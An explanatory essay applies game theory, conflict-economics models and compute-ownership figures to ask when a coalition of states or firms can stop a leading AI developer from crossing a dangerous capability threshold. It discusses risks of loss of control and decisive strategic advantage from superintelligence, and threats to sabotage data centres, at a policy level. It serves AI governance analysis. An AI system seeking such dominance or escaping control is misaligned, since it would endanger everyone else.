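# When a coalition can stop a dominant AI developer from crossing a dangerous capability threshold

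## What blocking means, and how strong the actors are

Blocking means stopping the leading AI actor before its systems become capable enough to endanger everyone else or give it a permanent lead. The subject draws on the economics of conflict, nuclear strategy and arms control. It has become more important in practice because a handful of companies, nearly all of them American, now own most of the hardware that runs advanced AI, and most governments have little say over what those companies build.

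If one state held 40% of the world's AI computing power and four others held 15% each, the strongest would have nearly three times as much as any one of the others, but the four together would have 60%. They could pool their chips and try to build the better system first. They could refuse to sell the strongest state the parts and machines it needs. They could threaten to disable its data centres if it starts a dangerous project, or offer to stop their own work if it stops too and lets inspectors in. All of these options depend on the four staying together. If one changed sides, the strongest state's camp would have 55% and the remaining three would have 45%.

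The strongest state in this example is the leader, meaning the single state or company that is ahead in AI and nearest the danger point. A coalition is a group of other actors that coordinate to stop the leader. Its members need not like one another. One precedent in *The Coalition* is the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a decade-long civil war to fight Japan. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants a halt to the most dangerous AI development.

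### The threshold, prevention and displacement

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability beyond which the leader becomes uncatchable or the danger to others becomes unacceptable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes both dangers. A state that hurries may lose control of its AI, which would endanger every other state. Even a state that keeps control of a sufficiently capable AI threatens its peers' survival, because it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others.

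Hendrycks and his co-authors also split military advantage into two tiers. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance by using a cyberweapon to destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" can defeat the nuclear deterrent too. The tier a coalition tries to block therefore affects which states have reason to join. A nuclear-armed state might tolerate a rival's subnuclear dominance, but that rival could already subdue a state without nuclear weapons.

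Nobody can measure the capability of a system that does not exist yet, so a treaty needs a line drawn through something visible. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to restrict the scale of AI training and certain kinds of research. (Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.)

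Stopping the leader can result in prevention, where nobody crosses the threshold, or displacement, where a member of the coalition crosses it instead. Several formal models count displacement as a success because their only criterion is whether the leader wins. That is a mistake if the fear is loss of control, because an uncontrolled system is no safer when a coalition member builds it. If the fear is domination, displacement helps the member that crosses and perhaps its close allies, but leaves everyone else dominated by a different actor. In the five-state example, three of the four partners in a joint AI project would therefore have good reason to ask who controls it.

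### Four routes

A coalition has four ways to block the leader, and it can combine them.

- It can outgrow the leader, by pooling chips, money and researchers until its combined capability grows faster than the leader's.
- It can deny the leader inputs, by withholding the chips, chip-making equipment and cloud services that a frontier project needs.
- It can threaten the leader's project with sabotage, the arrangement that Hendrycks and his co-authors call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).
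- It can agree on limits that bind the leader and the coalition alike, and verify that everyone keeps to them.

Outgrowing the leader is the route most likely to end in displacement, since the members must approach the threshold themselves. It is also the hardest route for weak states. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers against developing frontier AI themselves because catching up with the United States looks very hard. Denial needs fewer participants. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could enforce a ban on superintelligence without worldwide adoption. But an embargo restrains only its target, and members that keep their own chips can continue developing AI. An agreement that covers everyone would restrain the members too, which is why Scher and colleagues want the coalition to be led by the United States and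 China, the two states most likely to lead in AI.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rated several of these futures by risk. They rated an American national project to gain control over global AI development as high risk for loss of control, war and lasting bad government. They rated a world of mutual sabotage threats as middling for loss of control and high for war. They rated an internationally agreed halt as low for both and middling for bad government, but listed "difficult to implement" first among its drawbacks. These are the judgements of two researchers at MIRI, which favours the halt, but they distinguish the risks of the contest from those of the technology, which is impossible in a model that scores only who wins.

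### Nash equilibrium and two games

Whichever route a coalition takes, it has to ask what each actor would gain by defecting. A set of choices, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown below with two AI powers, A and B. The numbers are illustrative, higher is better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

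| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each side gains by breaking it.

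Now let other states punish anyone who races alone, at a cost to the racer of 2. One payoff changes, from 4 to 2.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a hare. It has two equilibria, because A now does best to hold back if B holds back, but still does best to race if B races. A therefore needs enough confidence that B will hold back. If B holds back with probability p, holding back earns A an average of 3p and racing earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is at least as good when p is at least one half.

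Punishment is one way to get from the first table to the second. If the leader came to believe that crossing the threshold would probably destroy it too, its expected reward for racing alone would also fall. Much of the disagreement over whether a coalition can work is about which table describes the leader's situation.

The assurance game gets harder with more players. Suppose five actors face the same payoffs and a single racer spoils the outcome for all who hold back. To hold back, each actor then needs at least a 50% chance that all four others will too. If their decisions are independent, each of the four must be about 84% likely to hold back, since 0.84⁴ is roughly 0.5. Nash equilibrium also rules out only gains from defecting alone. Two members might gain by leaving together even if neither would leave alone, and a two-player table cannot show that case.

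### Who has the computing power

Models of this kind need a number for each actor's strength, and they usually use compute, the total processing power of the actor's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, measures compute in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Owners* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. For example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

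AI compute is distributed very unevenly among countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the United States 72% of the compute installed since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. The United States would have an advantage of about 2.6 to 1 over a coalition of all other countries, including China. The five-state example, in which the four weaker states together outweigh the leader, therefore does not describe the present world if the leader is the United States and strength is measured by compute.

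China's share of world compute depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the compute in China, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* starts from the same ownership data but measures it in gigawatts of electricity, and puts China's share at about 11%.

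Chip efficiency probably explains much of the difference between 5% and 11%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of computing load for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Horinger therefore seems to get about half as much computation from each gigawatt.

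The balance of compute changes again if the leader is a company. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter. But several of these firms rent out their chips, and some of the most advanced developers own almost none. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025. The table below shows each developer's share of their combined total.

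| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Main source of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% | Rented, mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% | Rented, mostly from Google and Amazon |
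| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% | Parent company |

If OpenAI is the leader, its four rivals together have 2.5 times its compute, and three companies that rent compute to it could, on paper, cut off most of its supply. A single company is therefore much easier to outweigh than the United States as a whole. All five developers are also under one government, which could in principle restrain any of them or merge them into a single project. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap, so even the order of the top two is uncertain.

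The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million, while Epoch AI's figures for Google imply a total nearer 20 million, so the five used about a third of the world's capacity. The rest runs advertising systems, search features and other firms' products. A leader with enough money could rent or buy some of that capacity, and a coalition that counted only frontier laboratories would miss it. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

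The size of individual sites matters too, because a very large data centre can host a large project but is also a conspicuous target. As of November 2026, the largest is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has 7% of its capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Yet SpaceX's own AI developer ranked last of the five in the table, and SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

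All these shares will soon be out of date, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. An actor's access to new chips therefore soon matters more than the stock it already has. Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Europe 2031 nonetheless assumes that China's share will rise to around 15% by 2031. Both could be right only if China obtains many foreign chips or the foreign components to make its own, so the 15% forecast depends partly on decisions that other governments have yet to make.

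### How far behind the followers are

A capability lag is the time a follower takes to match a level the frontier has already reached. In 2026 Epoch AI put open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, about four months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

These lags are short compared with the gap in hardware. The United States has about seven times China's compute. World capacity has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's report. At that rate, a country with a seventh of another's compute is some 20 months behind it. At the slower 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI finds in chip sales since 2024, it is 26 months behind. Followers can copy published methods and learn from the leader's released products, which takes far less compute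 than developing the methods first. The leader also uses much of its hardware to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and running its products.

A small lag may still give a coalition false comfort. Comparisons of released models leave out what the leader keeps in-house, and followers who depend on the leader's publications would fall further behind if it stopped publishing. When progress speeds up, a four-month lag becomes a larger gap in capability. The lag also doesn't measure the coalition's response window, the time it has to respond to a secret advance before it is too late.

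### Why compute, lag and military power rank actors differently

Compute share measures how much AI an actor can train and run, and capability lag measures how good its best system is. Military power, the ability to hurt an opponent or survive its attack, for now depends mostly on other things. Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute but has no army. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals but owns too few AI chips to have its own category in Epoch AI's ownership data. Taiwan is a minor military power compared with the United States or China, but it matters greatly to a coalition that wants to deny the leader inputs, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

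The measures may converge. Hendrycks and colleagues expect economic power to depend increasingly on AI chips as automated workers take over more human work, and they list ways AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, such as finding submarines or mobile missile launchers. Until that happens, any formula that converts compute share directly into a chance of winning a war relies on a relationship nobody has measured. Forethought advises middle powers to keep a nuclear second-strike capability, the means to retaliate after absorbing an attack, and to build factories, robots and batteries. Russia, France and Britain together would probably hold no more than a few per cent of the world's AI compute, but each could still inflict ruinous damage on a country that attacked its territory.

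## How much combined power a coalition needs, and when it holds together

The simplest rule for a contest between a leader and a coalition is that the side with more total power wins. Under that rule, the four weaker states in the five-state example would certainly win, because they have 60% of the power and the leader has 40%. A coalition with 50.1% would be just as certain to win. Real contests are less predictable, because a stronger army can lose a battle and a laboratory with fewer chips can find the better method first.

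### From relative power to a chance of winning

Economists who study conflict replace the simple rule with a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' relative strength into a probability of winning. In the version named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a coalition with combined power a beats a leader with power d with probability

a^k / (a^k + d^k)

Here k is the decisiveness exponent, which measures how strongly an advantage in power raises the chance of winning. When k is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the power. When k is very large, the stronger side almost always wins, as under the simple rule. When k is below 1, the weaker side's chance of winning is greater than its share of the power.

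A coalition with 55% of the power is 1.22 times as strong as a leader with 45%. At k = 1 it wins 55% of the time. At k = 4 its odds are 1.22⁴ to 1, or about 2.23 to 1, so it wins 69% of the time. At k = 10 the odds are 7.4 to 1 and it wins 88% of the time.

Under the same formula, a coalition needs (p / (1 − p))^(1/k) times the leader's power to win with probability p.

| k | Chance of winning with 55% of the power | Share of power needed for a 90% chance | Share of power needed for a 99% chance |
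|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 60% | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 69% | 63.4% | 75.9% |
| 10 | 88% | 55.5% | 61.3% |

So a bare majority of power is enough only if a small advantage in power makes winning very likely (a high k), or if the coalition can accept a high risk of failure. If failure means an uncontrolled superintelligence, a coalition might well want a 99% chance of success, which takes about three-quarters of all the power at k = 4. No one seems to have measured k for a contest over AI. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025), which models power struggles inside authoritarian regimes, suggests that k is probably 1 or more in real conflicts, but bases this on casual observation.

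When k is above 1, allies also gain by fighting together. If all five states in the example fight separately at k = 2, each with a chance of winning proportional to the square of its power, the chance that one of the four weaker states wins is 36%. If those four fight as one side, their chance is 69%. At k = 1, it is 60% either way. A high k also makes each defection more damaging. At k = 4, the coalition's chance of winning falls from 84% to 31% if one of the four joins the leader.

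If compute were the right measure of power, a coalition of every country except the United States would win 28% of the time at k = 1, 13% at k = 2 and 2% at k = 4. A weaker coalition should therefore prefer contests with a lower k, where differences in power have less effect on who wins.

### Why the weaker partners may refuse

Even a coalition that is sure to win may never form. The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin showed why in a 2008 model of a junta, a small group that holds power without any rules for sharing it. In their model, the more powerful side always wins and removes the losers, who get nothing. Any group of survivors can then turn on the rest. Members can't make binding promises about what they will do after a victory, so each has to work out how its partners will treat it then.

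Polborn and Polborn illustrate the model with four actors whose powers are 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker actors have a combined power of 21, enough to remove the leader. But the second-strongest actor could then remove the other two, who have only 10 between them. Those two foresee this and fear that actor more than the leader, so they refuse to join the coalition and the leader stays in place.

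The leader cannot attack either. It has 20 units of power against the others' combined 21, so it needs an ally, and any ally would be its next target. Once any one member is gone, even the weakest, with 3, the others have at most 18 between them and the leader could remove them all. So all four stay in place. Tullock had expected a junta to shrink over time to a single man as members plotted against one another. Acemoglu and his colleagues found that mutual distrust can instead keep several members in power.

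The outcome depends heavily on how power is divided inside the coalition. If one unit moves from the 11 to the 7, the powers become 20, 10, 8 and 3. The three weaker actors still have 21 in total, but after a victory the actor with 10 would face a combined 11 from the other two. No two of them would combine against the third either, because the weaker of the two would then be left alone with a stronger partner. All three can therefore join the coalition safely and defeat the leader.

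Partners of nearly equal strength can run into a different problem. Suppose the four weaker states in the five-state example hold 16%, 15%, 14.6% and 14.4% of the power instead of 15% each. After the leader's defeat, the three smaller partners can expel the largest, since they have 44% against its 16%. Those three are then safe from one another, for the reason just given, and each gets a bigger share by expelling the largest partner than by expelling anyone else. The largest partner would therefore refuse to join, leaving the other three with 44% of the power against the 56% held by the leader and the largest partner.

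*Too Big to Prevail*, a working paper on coalitions whose members can renegotiate how to divide the prize after the coalition forms, also predicts that a player can be worse off for being too strong, and it reports experiments that confirm this. In an AI coalition, the largest member may therefore fear that the others will use its resources and then exclude it, just as small members may fear the largest.

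All of this assumes that members look several moves ahead. Jandoc and Juarez (2019) tested a similar coalition game on people and found that players behaved more as the farsighted model predicts as they gained experience. Governments facing an AI threshold for the first time would lack that experience, and inexperienced players may join coalitions they should avoid. For example, short-sighted members with power 7 and 3 would help the member with 11 defeat the one with 20, and the member with 11 would then remove them, which is displacement.

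### What changes when the outcome is uncertain

The actor with power 7 refuses to join in the cases above because the actor with power 11 is certain to beat it afterwards. Polborn and Polborn replace the simple rule with the contest success function and find that coalitions can form even when the partners fully expect to fight each other later, because the weaker partner then has some chance of winning that second fight.

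They study three actors, with powers x, y and z from weakest to strongest, which add up to 1. In peace each receives a share of the benefits equal to its power. If the two weaker actors defeat the strongest, they fight each other, because for any k above 1 the stronger of two survivors expects to gain by attacking. The weakest actor's expected payoff from joining is its chance of winning both fights:

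(x + y)^k / ((x + y)^k + z^k) × x^k / (x^k + y^k)

The stronger partner always wants to attack if the two together have more power than the leader, so the weaker partner decides whether the coalition forms. It joins if it expects to get more from attacking than x, its share in peace. This is the case when k is below a critical value that depends on how power is divided. Above that value, the weaker partner is too likely to lose the second fight.

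The table below applies their formula to a coalition with 55% of the power against a leader with 45%. Only the split between the coalition's two partners changes.

| Weaker partner's power | Stronger partner's power | Weaker partner's expected share if it joins, at k = 4 | Critical k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 28% | 32% | about 27 |
| 26% | 29% | 27% | about 6.4 |
| 25% | 30% | 22% | none; it refuses at every k above 1 |

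In the bottom row, the coalition has a 69% chance of beating the leader at k = 4. But the weaker partner then has only a 33% chance of beating the stronger one, so its overall chance of winning is about 23% (69% of 33%), less than the 25% it already has. A shift of two percentage points between the partners is therefore enough to prevent an otherwise almost unbreakable coalition from ever forming by agreement.

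The coalitions that do form are little help for prevention, because once fighting starts in this model, it continues until one actor is left. If the leader loses, one of the partners takes its place. In the middle row at k = 4, the leader ends up with everything 31% of the time, the stronger partner 42% and the weaker partner 27%.

An actor can also force a reluctant partner to fight by attacking first. Suppose the actor with 30% attacks the leader without waiting for agreement. The actor with 25% can no longer choose peace, because whoever wins will attack it next. At k = 4, standing aside gives it a 13% chance of ending up on top, mostly by winning a later fight with the leader. Joining the attack gives it 22%. So it joins, although it would have preferred peace at 25%, and the attacker's chance rises to 47%. Polborn and Polborn find that such attacks become more common as k rises, while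 voluntary coalitions become rarer. They suggest that some governments entered the First World War this way, after an ally had started it. An AI power ranked second might start a confrontation with the leader that weaker states had declined to start.

Very weak actors, by contrast, sit out a fight between two much stronger ones, because their help would change little and staying out means one fight instead of two. In this model, the third actor never joins the stronger side, because it would risk being removed in the first fight and then face the stronger opponent in the second. That result would probably not hold if the leader could pay for support or guarantee an ally's safety, neither of which Polborn and Polborn allow.

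Waiting is also unsafe for the coalition if the leader has more than half the power. If k is above 1 and fighting has no cost, such a leader does better by attacking both rivals at once than by staying at peace. For example, a leader with 72% of the power would win 87% of the time at k = 2.

Distributions of power that no actor wants to disturb are rare. They occur mainly where the two weaker actors together are barely stronger than the leader, and there are practically none above k = 20. Polborn and Polborn also prove that if the actors move in any specific order that gives each a chance to attack, the set of peaceful cases stays the same or shrinks, so these results may overstate how common peace would be.

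The destructiveness of war can protect strong actors from each other but leave a weak one exposed. Polborn and Polborn give an example with powers of 10%, 40% and 50% at k = 2.2, where nobody attacks if war destroys nothing. If every battle instead destroys part of the prize, and evenly matched battles destroy the most, the two strongest actors no longer want to fight each other. The leader can then remove the weakest while the second-strongest stands aside, which raises the leader's expected payoff from 50% to about 52%.

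The same cost can also help a coalition. Under this cost formula, the partners with 25% and 30%, who could never agree before, would both gain from joining forces at k = 5.5, because the stronger partner would no longer gain from attacking the weaker one afterwards. This works only in a narrow range of k. At k = 5 the cost of fighting the leader is too high, and at k = 6 the stronger partner would attack the weaker one.

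### When winners can take resources

Removing the losers entirely is an extreme prize, and in two older models winners can instead take some of the losers' resources and leave them in existence. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) gave each state a divisible resource that it both wants and fights with. They asked whether a balance of power could keep every state sovereign when nobody enforces agreements. They found at least one world where it does, though they compared that world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

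Polborn and Polborn summarise a model in which stability requires one state to hold exactly half of the resources. The others together can match that state but cannot overpower it. None of them should help it gain more, because with more than half it could overpower them all.

In the model in Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006), any group can take wealth from any less powerful group, at no cost and with certainty. Jordan looked for a stable set, a collection of wealth distributions that forward-looking actors would not upset, and interpreted it as a balance of power that emerges from the contest itself. Suppose wealth is the only source of power and three actors hold 50, 25 and 25. The largest could rob either of the others if its victim had no help. But the third actor can see that it would be next, so it helps the victim. Together they hold 50, so the largest cannot take from them.

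These models give coalition members a reason to defend one another that does not depend on trust, but they require measuring power more precisely than any government can. Epoch AI's estimates of developers' compute, for example, are far too uncertain to show whether a leader holds 49% or 51%. A stable distribution also may not exist. In *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) allowed members to contribute unequally to a group's power and found that with three actors there is either a single stable set or none.

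### How well the models fit AI

The junta models differ most from the AI case in what happens if nobody acts. In the models, power is fixed, and an actor that refuses to join a coalition keeps its present share. An AI leader may be growing towards a threshold, so a state that refuses now may have a much smaller share later. The weaker partner should therefore compare joining the coalition with living with a leader that has crossed the threshold.

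This can reverse a partner's refusal to join. For example, suppose the partner with 25% of the power, whose stronger partner has 30%, would get nothing by staying out if the leader crossed the threshold, and would keep its 25% otherwise. At k = 4 it expects 22% from joining, so it should join if it thinks the leader has more than about a 10% chance of crossing. At k = 10 it expects only 12%, so that chance would have to be above about 51%. Fear of the strongest partner is therefore less likely to keep a partner from joining when the leader is visibly close to the threshold, and more likely to when strength decides almost everything.

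Growth also affects the partners' relations with each other. If the winners of the first fight seize the leader's chips, their relative power may change before a second fight, and a partner that looked safe before the first might no longer be safe. Jandoc's dissertation, *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, examines coalitions whose members gain power in line with the resources they win, and finds cases in which the surviving coalition no longer holds together.

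A coalition can also block an AI project without removing the leader. If it stops a data centre or obtains a halt, the leader still has its economy, its army and most of its chips. In the example of 20, 11, 7 and 3, the strongest partner (11) can threaten the two weaker ones (7 and 3) only after the leader (20) is gone. A leader that has stopped short of the threshold could still help them resist. The strongest partner could instead cross the threshold itself while the leader is held back, and in AI this is what the weaker partners would most likely fear.

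The models also add up the members' power as if they were one actor. Real partners have incompatible chips, rival companies and secrets to protect. If a coalition with 55% of the power loses a fifth of it to poor coordination, it effectively has 44% against the leader's 45%. Total power also matters more on some routes than on others, as Taiwan's importance to an embargo shows. Polborn and Polborn prove their results only for three actors and leave larger groups to later work. The 2008 model covers more actors, but only by assuming that the stronger side always wins.

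### Commitments that would reassure the weaker members

In these models, the strongest partner cannot reassure the others by promising to behave well after the victory, because nothing would enforce the promise once the leader is gone. It has to change what it is able to do before the victory.

A coalition member strong enough to overpower its partners could give up some of its power. Fan (2019), whose work Polborn and Polborn cite, extended the 2008 model so that actors can destroy part of their own power to make an alliance credible. This works if the coalition has power to spare. Suppose the leader has a power of 20 and the coalition members have 13, 8 and 4. The strongest member could cut its power to 11. The coalition would still have 23 against the leader's 20, and the strongest member could no longer overpower the other two, who have 12 together. If the members instead have 11, 7 and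 3, this fails. The strongest member would have to go below 10 to stop threatening the other two, and then the coalition would have less than 20.

Joint control could solve that second case. Suppose the member with 11 units of power places 2 of them in a facility that runs only with the consent of all three coalition partners. The coalition still has 21 units against the leader, but its strongest member now has only 9 to use against the others, who have 10 between them. For an AI coalition, the shared units might be data centres on the weaker members' territory, or chips that need authorisation from several governments. If the strongest member could seize the site or bypass the authorisation, the weaker members should count the chips as belonging to it, even if ownership is shared on paper.

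A mutual defence pact among the smaller members requires less of them, but it protects them only if their combined power exceeds the largest member's. The members with powers of 7 and 3 could promise to defend each other and would still lose to the member with 11. Adding a fourth member with a power of 2 would change that, because the three smaller members would then have a combined power of 12. Members that can retaliate with nuclear weapons need less of this protection until some partner's AI is capable enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent.

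The most direct remedy is to apply the same limits to every member as to the leader, as Scher and colleagues do in their proposed agreement. If inspectors can confirm that the strongest partner is not approaching the threshold either, the weaker members have much less reason to fear a victory over the leader. The strongest partner must then give up its own chance to cross the threshold. A partner that joined in the hope of displacing the leader would refuse, so proposing these limits early would reveal its aim to the other members.

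## When a coalition can outgrow the leader

An AI developer's capability keeps growing, whereas each actor's power in the junta models is fixed. That growth may speed up once the developer's own systems help to build their successors. A coalition that is stronger than the leader today could therefore fall behind without any conflict, and a weaker coalition could catch up.

*The Singleton Attractor* (Langley, 2026) adds growth and a capability threshold to the problem and examines how large a coalition has to be. It is a manuscript on the author's website that no journal has refereed. A singleton in this model is an actor whose capability outgrows everyone else's without limit. Langley had already described the model and many of its simulations in a blog post, *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, under the name ninjahawk. The post credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the growth equation and Steve Omohundro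 with the idea that capable systems will acquire resources because resources help with almost any goal.

### Growth, resources and the threshold

The growth law is

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) · R/Rmax

Here S is an actor's capability, dS/dt is its growth rate, and R/Rmax is the actor's share of all available resources. The exponent β measures how quickly returns diminish as capability rises.

Suppose one actor has all the resources and starts at a capability of 1. If β is 0.5, it takes 2 units of time to reach 4 and another 4 units to reach 16, so each fourfold gain takes longer than the last. If β is 0, growth is exponential and every fourfold gain takes the same time. If β is −0.3, growth is super-exponential, meaning each fourfold gain takes less time than the last, and capability in the model becomes infinite after 3.3 units. In reality, growth would speed up until some limit outside the model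 stopped it.

The capability threshold, T, is the level at which β turns from positive to negative. In one of ninjahawk's tests, two actors began with nearly equal capabilities. After 6.8 units of time, the stronger actor had 1.55 times the weaker's capability if β never changed, and about 19 million times if β fell to −0.3 at the threshold.

A second rule divides the resources:

R_i / Rmax = S_i^α / (S_1^α + S_2^α + … )

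The resource exponent α measures how strongly an actor's capability raises its share of the common pool. If two actors have capabilities of 2 and 1, the stronger one gets 59% of the resources at α = 0.5, 67% at α = 1 and 80% at α = 2.

Together, the two rules make an actor's percentage growth rate proportional to S^(α − β). If α is larger than β, the stronger actor grows faster in percentage terms and its lead widens, while if α is smaller, the weaker actor gains on it. We write g for α − β in the formulas below.

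The model holds the total pool of resources constant, although the world's stock of AI chips is growing very quickly. A larger pool speeds up every actor by the same factor, so the threshold is crossed sooner, but the same actor crosses it first.

### The blocking condition

Langley's main example has two coalition members, each with a capability of 1.0, against a leader with 1.1. The threshold is 3, and β is 0.5 for capabilities below it. Neither member alone could beat the leader, because the leader starts ahead and grows at least as fast in absolute terms.

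Now treat the coalition as a single actor whose capability, P, is the sum of its members' capabilities. If x is the leader's capability, the two growth rates are

dP/dt = P^(1 − β) · P^α / (P^α + x^α)

dx/dt = x^(1 − β) · x^α / (P^α + x^α)

Both have the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it, along with time:

dP / P^(1 + g) = dx / x^(1 + g)

This equation links each level of the coalition's capability to the level the leader has reached at the same moment. Langley requires every member to reach T, so a coalition of N members that each start at c has to grow from Nc to NT. The leader has to grow from its starting level, x0, to T. When g is above 0, the coalition gets there first or ties if

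(Nc)^(−g) − (NT)^(−g) ≤ x0^(−g) − T^(−g)

In the example, the coalition starts at 2.0 and has to reach 6, while the leader starts at 1.1 and has to reach 3. At α = 1, g is 0.5, the left side is 0.299 and the right side is 0.376, so the coalition wins. At α = 0.6, the left side is 0.097 and the right side is 0.095, so the coalition narrowly loses. The two sides are equal when α is about 0.64.

A higher α helps the coalition here because it gives the larger side more than its proportional share, and the coalition is the larger side. But the leader has less far to go, because it needs to multiply its capability by 2.7, while the coalition has to triple its own.

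### The coalition that fails, and the ones that succeed

The same post reports an eight-member coalition that loses. Each member again has a capability of 1.0 against the leader's 1.1, and α is 1. The coalition receives 88% of all resources but divides them eight ways, so each member gets about 11%. The leader gets 12% and reaches the threshold first.

That result seems inconsistent with the blocking condition. Under the condition, two members are enough at any α above 0.64, and eight would need an α of only about 0.54, so eight should win easily at α = 1.

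ninjahawk explains the failure by calling coalition pooling self-defeating, since it keeps any one member from gathering resources quickly enough. But at α = 1, pooling makes no difference to anyone's share. Eight unallied actors with a capability of 1.0 would each get 1.0 out of a total of 9.1, which is the same 11%. The leader wins because it starts ahead of every member and the alliance does nothing to change that. This may also be why no member left in the simulations of defection. At α = 1, a member that leaves neither gains nor loses resources.

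Langley also plotted N against α in a phase diagram showing which combinations let a coalition block the leader. The coalition succeeded in 56 cases, all of which ended in displacement.

The equations guarantee that outcome, because every actor's growth rate is always positive and no actor can choose to stop. A coalition in this model can change who crosses the threshold and when, but it cannot keep everyone from crossing. The 56 cases are therefore poor evidence that real coalitions would end in displacement.

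### Pooled, separate and merged growth

The two-member success and the eight-member failure conflict because the two calculations treat the coalition differently. The recalculation below uses Langley's equations and starting values but is not in Langley's paper.

The figure of 0.64 assumes that the coalition grows as one pooled actor. With β at 0.5, one laboratory with a capability of 2 grows 1.41 times as fast as two laboratories that each have a capability of 1 and split the same resources. Two laboratories would grow at the faster rate only if they worked on a single shared system. That system would have to reach the threshold of 3 only once, but the condition requires the coalition to reach 6, as if each laboratory had to reach the threshold separately.

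Langley's own Theorem 6.1 assumes that members grow separately. Suppose they claim resources as a bloc, divide them equally, and each use their part on their own system. A member's growth rate is then

dc/dt = c^(1 − β) · N^(α − 1) · c^α / ((Nc)^α + x^α)

The factor N^(α − 1) combines the bloc's larger claim, N^α, with the division among N members. Dividing by the leader's growth rate and integrating as before gives the condition for members to reach T no later than the leader, again for g above 0:

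c^(−g) − T^(−g) ≤ N^(α − 1) · (x0^(−g) − T^(−g))

With two members, this requires an α of about 1.18, nearly twice Langley's figure. At α = 1, N^(α − 1) equals 1 whatever N is, so the condition reduces to c ≥ x0 and no number of weaker members is enough. Below α = 1, a bloc claims less than its members would separately, so adding members makes the condition harder to meet.

The condition is much simpler for a true merger, in which the coalition becomes one actor that starts at Nc and has to reach T. The coalition wins if Nc is greater than x0, at any α, because both sides follow the same growth law and whichever starts higher reaches T first. ninjahawk makes the same point, and adds that a merged coalition is simply a new contender with a higher starting capability.

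The table shows the lowest α at which members with a capability of 1.0 reach the threshold no later than a leader with 1.1.

| Members | Pooled growth, with every member required to reach T | Separate growth | Full merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.18 | any α |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1.09 | any α |
| 8 | 0.54 | 1.06 | any α |
| 100 | 0.52 | 1.03 | any α |

Increasing the number of separate members from two to a hundred lowers the required α only from 1.18 to 1.03. Merging the members matters far more than their number.

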